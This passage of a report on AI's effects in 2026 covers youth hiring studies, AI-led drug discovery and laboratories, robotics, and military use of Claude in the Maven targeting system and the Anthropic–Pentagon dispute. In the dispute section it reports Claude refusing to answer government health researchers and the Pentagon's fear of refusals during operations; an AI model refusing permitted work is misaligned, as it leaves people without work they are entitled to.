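Newer figures show a similar pattern but don't establish its cause. ADP Research found that in June 2026 employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs was 4.3% lower than a year before, compared with a fall of 0.2% for workers of all ages in such jobs. Anthropic's March 2026 paper found that the rate at which young people entered exposed jobs had dropped by 14% since 2022. According to TechInformed, that result was barely statistically significant, and some of the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to school.

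### The Danish registers

Danish data can show whether the firms that use AI are the ones cutting back, which the American data cannot. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including customer support, office clerks, accountants and software developers. About 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces gave complete answers in late 2024. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's pay, hours and occupation.

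About 43% of these workplaces encouraged the use of chatbots. Where an employer also provided its own chatbot and training, 93% of workers had used a chatbot at work, 28% used one daily, and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day.

Pay records show almost no effect from chatbots. Chatbot users earned more than non-users, but they had done so before chatbots existed. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how each group's earnings changed after November 2022, and found no difference. Their estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2% by the end of 2024. They also found no earnings gain for daily users or for workers who reported large time savings. When asked, 97.7% of users said that chatbots had not changed their earnings.

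Employment didn't change either. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots kept the same total hours as those that did not, again to within 2%. Jobs for young workers declined in several of the exposed Danish occupations, as in the United States, but no faster at firms that had adopted chatbots. The largest effect consistent with the data is a drop of a third of a percentage point in the share of young workers at an adopting workplace. Since 43% of workplaces had adopted chatbots, adoption could explain at most about 0.14 points of the national decline of about 0.6 points.

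Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some had taken on new ones, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use. Teachers, including some who had never used a chatbot, reported having to detect homework written by AI. Users were also somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 points faster than other workers' earnings. Most of these moves were into IT support and clerical jobs. Fewer were into customer support, perhaps because its staff have to work inside a fixed system and cannot choose their own tools.

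### How both results can hold

The American study compares occupations with each other, and the Danish one compares firms that adopted chatbots with firms that did not. The two methods give different results if employers cut hiring whether or not they have adopted chatbots. If every firm in a country hired 10% fewer junior accountants because managers expected AI to do the work soon, a comparison of occupations would show the drop, but a comparison of adopting and non-adopting firms would not, since both had cut equally. Humlum and Vestergaard name this kind of hiring freeze, in which young people lose jobs because of AI before it can do the work, as a possible explanation of the Danish decline, along with the general state of the economy.

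Firm records can also miss work that a company outsources. Klarna's support staff largely worked for outside contractors, so most of the work its assistant took over never appeared on Klarna's payroll. A study of only Klarna's own employees might conclude that the assistant had no effect.

The more obvious difference is timing. The Danish records stop in December 2024, five months before Claude Code became generally available, and a chatbot that drafts an email is a much weaker substitute for a junior employee than an agent that finishes a task. The Danish study may therefore have measured the effects of a technology that offices have since replaced. But most of the American gap also appeared before agents were widely used. It had reached 15% by July 2025, when few offices used agents, and grew only four more points, to 19%, in the first year of widespread use. If AI caused the whole gap,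 most of it came from chatbots or the expectation of better systems, and the Danish result makes the chatbot explanation hard to believe.

It seems likely that AI has reduced entry-level hiring in exposed American jobs somewhat, but by less than 19%, and that part of the reduction reflects what managers expect AI to do rather than what it already does. To estimate the effect better, economists would need to know which firms use agents and whom those firms hired in 2025 and 2026. ADP removes employers' identities from the data it gives to Stanford, so economists can't match those hiring records to firms' use of agents. Denmark's registers will allow this matching once somebody repeats the survey.

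## Drug discovery and other work that needs physical steps

Agents in Anthropic's offices spent much of their time waiting for people, and an agent working on a new medicine also has to wait for cells to grow and for patients to recover or get worse. Several heads of AI companies have nevertheless named medicine as one of the great uses of powerful AI, and Anthropic's chief executive has made the most detailed case for it.

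### Amodei's argument

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that AI could bring 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of the arrival of "powerful AI". He defined this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone on tasks for days or weeks, can operate laboratory equipment through a computer, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, or much later. Slow progress in medicine with the weaker models of 2025 therefore doesn't refute his prediction.

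Amodei starts from the economic idea that more of one resource doesn't help when another is in short supply, as when an air force with too few planes adds pilots. He names five things that can limit what more intelligence achieves. Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed, and many experiments have to be done in sequence. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are many theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead. Laws, habits and ethics restrict what people can do, for instance in clinical trials. Finally, nobody can get around physical laws. He expects some of the other limits to loosen with time, since a clever enough system might learn from cells in a dish what now requires a live animal.

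Amodei argues that intelligence would help biology more than most biologists think. They usually picture AI as a tool for analysing data, and analysis can't make bad data better. He pictures a virtual biologist that designs experiments, tells robots or people how to run them, and invents new ways to measure things. He estimates that biology has about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as CRISPR gene editing, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks they could come at least ten times as fast with many more talented researchers.

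Amodei's evidence comes from the history of biology. The same few people often make several of the major discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. Most of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so many copies of an AI system could work on them at the same time. Amodei doubts that 100 years of progress could fit into a single year, because some experiments can't start until others have finished.

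The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. In the 1980s, CRISPR was one of a great many oddities in bacterial DNA, and working out which ones deserve attention takes experiments as well as ideas. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, points out that even E. coli, the most studied microbe, has hundreds of genes whose function nobody knows. Its author wants faster experiments and better measuring tools, and thinks Amodei agrees that speed and measurement are the main physical bottlenecks. The later steps also took a long time. Regulators approved the first CRISPR-based treatment in late 2023, eleven years after researchers showed how to aim CRISPR at a chosen piece of DNA.

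Amodei's answer to the problem of clinical trials is that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so it takes many patients to tell a real effect from chance. The statistics support him. In a simple comparison of two groups, the number of patients needed in each is roughly

n ≈ 16 (σ / δ)²

where δ is the drug's average effect and σ is the usual spread between patients. (This gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the customary 5% significance level.) If the effect is as large as the spread, 16 patients per group are enough. If it is a fifth as large, the trial needs 400. So a much better drug can have a much smaller trial, but not always a much shorter one, since in a slow disease the untreated patients need time to get worse. Amodei's example of speed is the COVID vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months. Those trials took place in a pandemic, when many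 volunteers were catching the disease.

### Rentosertib, from target to Phase 3

The drug furthest along is rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine, a company founded in 2014 to apply AI to drug discovery, calls rentosertib's Phase 3 trial the first for a drug from generative AI.

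Insilico began by looking for a target, a protein in the body whose activity a drug could usefully change. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how a program called PandaOmics ranked the candidates by combining data from patients' tissue samples with maps of how proteins influence one another and text from publications, grants and trial records. The team limited the search to new targets among the kinases, a class of enzyme that drugs can often block. The top-ranked kinase was TNIK, which earlier research had tied to several processes that cause scarring, but which nobody had studied as a target for this disease.

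Another program, Chemistry42, generated molecules to fit the pocket where TNIK normally binds ATP, the cell's fuel. Insilico had the most promising ones made and tested. The early versions blocked TNIK at very low concentrations, but liver enzymes broke them down too fast and they barely dissolved. Further work on those faults led to rentosertib.

Insilico Medicine's *From Start to Phase 1 in 30 Months* (2022) reports that the project took just under 30 months to reach its first safety trial in February 2022, so it began around September 2019. Phase 2 trials with patients began in mid-2023, according to the company's *First Generative AI Drug Begins Phase II Trials with Patients* (2023). Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the Phase 3 trial in July 2026, and the first patient took the drug on 9 September. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes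 well.

| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the target and designing the molecule | September 2019 to February 2021 | 18 |
| Animal studies and a tiny first dose in 8 volunteers | February 2021 to February 2022 | 12 |
| Phase 1 (safety, in 78 healthy people) | February 2022 to July 2023 | 16 |
| Phase 2a (71 patients) and preparing Phase 3 | July 2023 to September 2026 | 38 |
| Phase 3 (320 patients) and approval | September 2026 to 2029 or 2030 | 36 to 48 |

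The Phase 2a trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured how much air patients could force out of their lungs after a deep breath. Insilico Medicine reported that after 12 weeks, patients on 60 mg once a day had gained 98 millilitres on average, while those on a placebo had lost 20. The 71 patients were split into four groups, so each average comes from only about 18 people, and the lead investigator said that larger studies would have to confirm the result. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, a survey of new drugs for the disease, describes rentosertib as safe and tolerable, with rare side effects including liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium.

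### How much time AI saved

AI shortened the early work in the top row of the table. Insilico says this work usually takes 2.5 to 4 years, so finishing in 18 months saved 12 to 30 months. If regulators approve rentosertib in 2029 or 2030, the whole path will have taken 10 to 11 years, compared with 11 to 13.5 years without the saving, a cut of 8% to 20%. Even if Insilico had found the molecule instantly, more than eight years of work would have remained.

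This estimate relies on the company's own idea of a normal project. Insilico's cost comparison is less fair. The company compared its $2.6 million budget for the work up to choosing the molecule with about $430 million for typical preclinical work. The larger figure matches a well-known estimate of the cost per approved drug, which includes the cost of all the failed projects.

Biology was only part of the reason the trials were slow. Patients in Phase 2a took the drug for 12 weeks, about 7% of the 38 months in that row. The rest of the time went to things like recruiting patients at 22 sites, analysing the results, talking to regulators and setting up the next trial. AI could speed up some of the paperwork. Phase 3 has a longer minimum length, because each patient takes the drug for 52 weeks.

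Choosing better drug targets could save more time than choosing them faster. Ren and colleagues note that companies often learn they chose the wrong target at the start only when the drug fails in Phase 2 years later. If AI picked targets that failed less often, companies would waste fewer of those years. One drug isn't enough to show whether AI does this. By July 2026 Insilico had nominated 31 candidate molecules, of which regulators had cleared 13 for human trials and one had reached Phase 3.

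### What general models have added

Insilico discovered rentosertib with specialized AI tools rather than a general AI system. PandaOmics included language models to read text, but neither it nor Chemistry42 can do unrelated tasks such as drafting a letter. Insilico had also chosen the molecule almost two years before ChatGPT came out.

General models have since begun to run specialised programs of this kind. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test in which Claude designed proteins to stick to 15 biological targets, a common first step towards a drug. TecnoAndroid's *Claude entra in laboratorio* reports that Claude chose which part of each target to aim at, used specialised software to generate candidate structures and refined them repeatedly, while people controlled access and infrastructure. Two outside companies made and tested the proteins, and Claude succeeded on 14 of the 15 targets.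 Developing such a protein into a medicine would still take years. At Insilico's pace with rentosertib, a project started in August 2026 would reach Phase 1 in early 2029 and approval around 2036.

Anthropic also set up its own biology laboratory. The company's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that Claude agents found the system by searching DNA data, with only high-level direction from scientists. The system's function is still unknown, and Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that a dispute over the finding began within weeks. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, told Reuters that laboratory work would remain the final test in biology for some time. The company has no plans for human trials, partly because it doesn't want to compete with drug companies, according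 to The Insider's account of the interview, *Anthropic открыла собственную биолабораторию*.

### Two laboratories under a model's direction

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described an experiment in which GPT-5 directed Ginkgo's robotic laboratory in Boston. The aim was to make a protein more cheaply by cell-free synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-open cells in place of living ones. The mixture has many interacting ingredients, and OpenAI says intuition alone is a poor guide to the best recipe. GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures, the robots made them and measured the protein, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* reports six rounds and 36,000 reactions. The cost fell to $422 per gram, from $698 for the best earlier result. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab*,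 the companies' paper, reports this as a 40% reduction, along with a 27% higher yield.

People did a good deal of the work. Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty told Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, that staff of the two companies chose the problem, the measure of success and the limits on what GPT-5 could try, while GPT-5 worked out the details of each experiment. People also loaded the chemicals. The biggest improvement came in the third round, when GPT-5 first had internet access and could read the paper by the team whose record it was trying to beat. In the same round, Ginkgo's scientists switched to a better DNA template and a better cell extract, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to the model. The 40% is also a comparison with another laboratory's record, and a fairer test would give the same robots and materials to human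 scientists or to ordinary optimisation software.

The model had more freedom in a project that Google and the Polish company Molecule.one ran in October 2026. Molecule.one had already worked on a similar project with OpenAI. In June, after 10,080 reactions in three months, the two companies announced an unexpected additive that improved a known reaction, according to XYZ's *Polski startup chwali się przełomem w wykorzystaniu AI w nauce*. For the October project, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Molecule.one's own system, Maria, had to come up with a research idea themselves. People asked only for valuable reagents that would make a new kind of reaction possible, in a single container to save money.

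According to ITHome's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, the project began on 2 October, and within three days the system proposed a way to remove one nitrogen atom from a molecule and join two common building blocks of drugs. On 12 October Maria took 30 minutes to plan 384 experiments, which chemists then adjusted. The robots started two days later, and Maria finished analysing the results six days after that. The reaction had failed to remove the nitrogen. Chemists traced the failure to two ingredients, used in nearly all 384 experiments, that reacted badly with each other. Neither the people nor the AI had anticipated this.

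One experiment without the bad pair had worked. The chemists ran some checks, and Gemini and Maria planned a new batch of 96 attempts without the pair. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that 37 of the 96 succeeded, as did six of seven in the last round. By 1 November the team knew that the reaction worked on a wide range of starting materials. The team also reported that the AI had misread some of the papers it cited.

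Running 384 experiments at once helped little because almost all of them contained the same mistake. The first batch took more than a week, and human chemists had to work out why it had failed. Still, going from a vague request to a useful new reaction in a month is very fast, and the AI came up with the idea.

### The tasks of a medical scientist

Epoch AI doubts that science will come first, because little of a scientist's job is pure thinking. It judged that six of the 14 tasks listed for medical scientists in O\*NET, the American job database, require only abstract reasoning, meaning work with words, logic, mathematics or code. Only one of those six was among the five most important tasks. The last column below gives a rough judgement, based partly on the cases above, of how each task had changed by late 2026.

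| Importance | Task (shortened) | Reasoning alone? | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | Handle toxic materials safely | No | Still needs hands |
| 91 | Evaluate effects of drugs, gases and microbes | No | Models can interpret the results |
| 87 | Plan and direct studies of disease | No | Models can plan experiments |
| 87 | Prepare and analyse tissue and cell samples | No | Still mostly needs hands |
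| 82 | Standardise doses and manufacturing methods | Yes | Doubtful, since it needs trial data |
| 78 | Develop new methods and instruments | No | Models can propose methods |
| 78 | Teach medicine and laboratory procedures | Yes | Doubtful for bench skills |
| 77 | Study health and bodily processes | No | Models can do the desk part |
| 75 | Write journal articles | Yes | Holds |
| 75 | Write grant applications | Yes | Holds |
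| 73 | Investigate the causes and spread of disease | No | Models can do the desk part |
| 70 | Use equipment such as electron microscopes | No | Models can run connected instruments |
| 67 | Confer with officials and industry on standards | Yes | Doubtful, since others must agree |
| 60 | Advise doctors and researchers | Yes | Holds |

Epoch AI's remark about the top five makes the pattern look stronger than it is. The six reasoning tasks make up 40% of the job when tasks are weighted by importance score, only slightly less than their 43% share by number.

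Its "no" labels still correctly answer its question, but they are a poor guide to what models can help with. Only two of the eight tasks are still mostly manual work. A model can now do a large part of each of the other six if the laboratory has robots or people to carry out its instructions. Laboratory instruments have also become easier to connect to models. Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, released in August 2026, translates a model's commands for different laboratory machines. In a trial at Carnegie Mellon University, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 judged its first result too poor, changed the settings and got a good enough one on the second try, without help.

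Several of the "yes" labels look too generous. For example, a model can write up a standard dose only after somebody has given the drug to people and measured what happened. Epoch AI's main conclusion, that AI can't yet replace a whole medical scientist, still holds. Its claim that ordinary jobs will be automated first is harder to assess, since the companies that tried to replace their support staff also found that whole jobs were harder to automate than tasks.

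### Driverless taxis and robot hands

Outside the laboratory, machines have done best at driving. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, started as a Google project in 2009 and said in February 2026 that it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Its software is specialised rather than general AI, but its history shows how long a machine can take to become reliable in the physical world. By September 2025 Waymo had driven 127 million miles without a human driver, and it reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads. American drivers have a little over one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so Waymo has not driven far enough for a firm comparison of deaths.

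Robots that can do many kinds of manual work are much further behind. The International Federation of Robotics counted almost 4.7 million industrial robots in factories in 2024, but most repeat fixed movements in a space arranged around them. Humanoid robots are meant to be more flexible, and the research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 of them in 2025. In one of the best-known trials, the American company Figure had its robots load metal parts for welding at a BMW factory in South Carolina. In November 2025 it reported that they had loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours over 11 months, which is fewer hours than one full-time worker would have worked in that time.

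Driving is easier than handling objects partly because a car has to avoid touching anything, while a hand has to touch things with the right force. A car also has only a few controls. A hand has many joints, and the objects it handles may be soft, slippery or partly hidden by its own fingers.

Language models also had far more data to learn from than robots have. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on about 15 trillion tokens of text, which would take a person about 750 million hours to read at 250 words a minute. Nobody has a comparable record of what fingers feel when they pick up a wet glass. Robot companies have to collect much of their data by having people steer robots through each movement at ordinary speed. If 1,000 people did this full time for a year, they would produce about 2 million hours of data. An hour of movement may teach a robot more than an hour of reading teaches a language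 model, but the gap is very large.

Robots also need more time and money to practice than software agents do. A coding agent that breaks a program can go back to the previous version, but a robot that drops a flask has to wait for someone to clean up. OpenAI could run 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem by assigning them more computers, but 10,000 robots would each need a body, a workplace and repairs.

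Laboratory robots avoid much of this because people have arranged the laboratory for them. The 96 and 384 experiments in the October project match the numbers of wells on standard laboratory plates, which a machine can fill with little vision or sense of touch. But Molecule.one's chief executive, Piotr Byrski, told TechCrunch that laboratories are so designed around people that automating one step usually creates a bottleneck at the next. His company built its laboratory and AI together to avoid this, which is much harder in a hospital ward or a kitchen.

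## Military planning and intelligence

A general AI system can do some of the desk work that comes before a military operation, such as reading reports, comparing sources and writing plans. Armed forces still need as many soldiers, ships and aircraft as ever, because robots are clumsy. Governments and companies choose uses for different reasons. A defence ministry pays for an advantage over its enemies rather than for higher sales, and in a war it may accept costs and risks that a bank would refuse.

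Almost all the detailed evidence comes from the United States, and much of it is public only because a dispute between the government and one of its suppliers went to court.

### Office work at the Pentagon

The largest confirmed use is ordinary office work. In December 2025 the Pentagon, the American defence department, opened GenAI.mil, a secure platform that gave its staff access to Google's Gemini. By June it had 1.5 million users a day (Constantin 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). In September the department added ChatGPT and Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, for a workforce of 3 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Later that month Graham (2026) reported a weekly total in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The June and September figures do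 not show that use grew over the summer, because someone who logs in once a week adds to the weekly total but to only one of the daily ones.

Staff presumably summarise and translate documents, as office workers elsewhere do, but a count of users can't confirm it. Officials have said that they use AI to generate reports for Congress. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) also says that Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, encourages staff to use the platform. Members of Congress rely on such reports to supervise the Pentagon and have no quick way to check them. If a model produces a false figure and a busy official misses it, members may repeat the error instead of catching it.

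### Confirmed and reported uses

The firmest evidence about work closer to the fighting is the list of undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. By January 2026 Anthropic's rules for these customers allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but this does not prove that agencies used Claude for all of these purposes.

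Officials have also confirmed that AI played some part in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for the American command in the Middle East, said of AI tools in general that they help soldiers "make smarter decisions faster", according to NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* (2026).

AI's role in the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026 is only partly confirmed. According to Semana's *Confirman que Estados Unidos usó inteligencia artificial para capturar a Nicolás Maduro* (2026), an appeals court ruling connects Claude with the operation, but only through a dispute over whether a contractor should have used it. The judges did not find that Claude located Maduro or establish what information it processed. Two people told Axios that the military had used Claude in the mission, but Axios could not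 find out what for.

The evidence for other uses is weaker still. In June a senior Pentagon official claimed that Grok had played a part in the strikes on Iran, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026). The California judge cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos Preview, the model at the centre of Project Glasswing. The agency would most likely use it to search code for flaws, whether to protect American systems or to break into foreign ones.

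### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented deployment in combat is the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted messages and other intelligence for military planners. Palantir began bringing Claude to defence and intelligence agencies in November 2024, according to the March 2026 *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. Anthropic only supplies the model, and the Pentagon and its contractors run it. More than 20,000 military staff were using Maven by May 2025, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, though they may not all have used Claude.

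Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays what unnamed sources told the Washington Post about Claude's role in Maven. According to these sources, Maven and Claude proposed hundreds of possible targets while the United States was preparing for war, gave exact coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. After each strike, the system analysed the results. The Guardian reported that Palantir's software also recommends a weapon and assesses the legal grounds for the strike.

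Suppose satellite images show aircraft and fuel trucks gathering at an airfield. The system might add the airfield to the target list, rank it above an empty barracks, and suggest a missile based on how many are in stock and how well they worked on other runways. An officer then accepts or rejects the proposal. No outside source has published how Maven divides these steps between Claude and its older, specialised software for recognising objects in images, so, as with rentosertib, it is hard to say how much of the result to credit to a general AI system.

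In exercises that began in 2020, 20 soldiers using Maven did work that had taken 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq, according to Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained*. Some of that saving in labour probably came before Claude, which was added years after the exercises started. In the war in Iran, American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month.

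The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before approving it for operations. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with people's. During operations, officers make the final decision, and the value of their check depends on how long they spend on it. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Seven officers working around the clock could check them all at ten minutes each, while an hour each would take 42 officers. Planners had chosen many of the targets before the war, so there may have been much more time to check them. Outsiders cannot tell whether the review was careful or a formality without knowing how many people checked the list and for how long.

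David Leslie, an ethicist at Queen Mary University of London, worries about "cognitive off-loading", in which a person feels detached from a decision because a machine has done the thinking. On the first day of the war, a missile struck a school in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported 165 dead, including many children. The school seems to have stood near a barracks, and the American military said it was looking into the reports. The Decoder's account gives no evidence that Maven proposed the target, so the strike is not a known failure of AI, but it shows how much harm one wrong entry in a list of a thousand targets can cause.

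*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm from American strikes in Somalia during early experiments with the system, before it included general models. Supporters of AI targeting often argue that it will spare civilians by making strikes more accurate.

Faster targeting has not won the war. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, found that after nearly nine months Iran was still striking American forces in the region. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely done what they were meant to do. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that leaders had confused the pace and scale of strikes with victory. This is another case of the bottleneck problem, because speeding up the slow work of choosing targets left the harder question of which strikes, if any, would make Iran stop fighting.

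### Anthropic's rules and the Pentagon's objections

Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil and told Anthropic to replace these rules with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

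Amodei's argument was partly technical. He told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written for, so "lawful" would be a weak limit. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, replied that a supplier should have no veto over military operations. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other companies had never raised them. Michael, who led the negotiations, said that Anthropic had offered in December to consider exceptions if the Pentagon called in real time, and he objected to that arrangement. He also feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation.

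On 27 February, hours before the bombing of Iran began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, and told defence contractors to stop all business with it. Commanders kept using Claude in Maven because they had no replacement ready.

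Hegseth had relied on two laws for the designation, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. The judge found that Anthropic had no technical means to carry out the feared sabotage, because a model does not change after delivery and the company can neither see the Pentagon's prompts nor switch the model off. Michael had also weakened the government's case by emailing Amodei, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, that they were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

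On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on the other law. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and the majority thought it reasonable to fear a refusal during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the dissenting judge would have required a malicious motive under this law too.

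The evidence for that fear was thin. The law firm Steptoe lists two pieces of it. The first is that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, probably the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Staff there were using the commercial Claude rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The second is the quarrel over a military operation, though Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to Claude's use in it. The worry is still reasonable, because no set of tests can show that a model will never refuse. But it applies to any model trained to refuse some requests, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

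On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former security officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would discourage developers from adopting safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has overturned rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018.

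### What speeds up military use and what slows it down

War makes saving time urgent. Commanders in Iran had a use for every hour that Maven saved, and they depended on it so heavily that they kept using it despite a presidential ban. The Pentagon can also pay for things that few other customers need, such as separate models and secure computers. Its July 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. That is less than 1% of Anthropic's annual rate of sales in February 2026, so the money alone hardly explains why the company wanted the work. The ban threatened far more of its revenue because it extended to other customers. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department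 of War*.

Fear of rivals also discourages slowing AI development. Graham quotes the Pentagon's top AI officer calling a slowdown "unilateral disarmament". Rivals can also use American models. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that an Iran-linked group had tried to use Claude to target American naval forces.

Secrecy rules slow the military's adoption of new AI models. Anthropic needed 18 months of vetting before it could support Top Secret projects, which is longer than most models stay the best available. Because the Pentagon also tests each new model before use, soldiers will often have an older one than the public does.

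Military planners and intelligence analysts have to deal with deliberate deception, which programmers and mathematicians mostly don't. An enemy can set up dummy missile launchers, send false radio messages or hide the real equipment. Testing an AI on ordinary work will not show whether it would be fooled by a trick the enemy has not tried yet. The AI's output is also hard to check afterwards. A satellite image can show that a building has collapsed without showing who was inside. Republic World reports a 10% false positive rate for Lavender, a specialised Israeli targeting system. If one in ten entries on a list of 1,000 targets were wrong, officers would have to find about 100 mistakes without knowing which entries to check.

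Someone must also be responsible for a killing. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) argues that AI does not reduce the need for human judgement in war. The American military agrees at least in principle, since it keeps officers in charge of the final decision. An officer who approves an AI's recommendation is formally responsible for it, but may have had only minutes to judge it, and it may be based on more material than anyone could read.

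### The rules in November 2026

International rules on military AI are still mostly plans. On 21 November, countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 128-member treaty that works by consensus, agreed in Geneva to have government experts draw up an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons within two years. The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger terms (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). On 20 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,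 Bessent says*). China's account of the meeting said that AI should stay "always under human control", according to the journalist Catherine Thorbecke. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Officers approve the targets that Maven proposes, so a rule against machines acting alone would probably not affect the main known use of AI in combat.

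### Uses that nobody announces

Agencies had access to Claude from November 2024, but the press did not report its part in a military operation until February 2026. The first report therefore gives only the latest possible date for the first use. Anthropic's observed exposure figures cannot show when use began, because they depend on records of what people do with Claude, and the company cannot see what the Pentagon asks its models.

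The public record is also uneven. Outsiders know far more about Claude's military work than about that of Gemini, ChatGPT or Grok, mainly because Anthropic went to court. If the company had accepted "all lawful uses", there would have been no lawsuit and probably much less public information. Pentagon officials announce how many people use GenAI.mil, but they have little reason to disclose that one system failed or that an enemy could learn to fool another. Armed forces in countries with less open courts and a weaker press may be using general AI in ways that will stay unknown for years.

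The absence of reports is weak evidence that a military use has not started. Contracts and security clearances are better early signs. The Pentagon signed its $200 million agreement with Anthropic seven months before the reports about Venezuela, though a forecaster could not have predicted a raid on Maduro from the size of the contract.

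## Everyday advice and information

More people use general AI for everyday advice and information, such as what to cook or whether a rash looks serious, than for anything else. They don't need a contract or a security clearance, and many pay nothing. Outsiders also know much more about this use than about military work, because AI companies sample their customers' conversations and publish aggregate statistics.

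### What people ask

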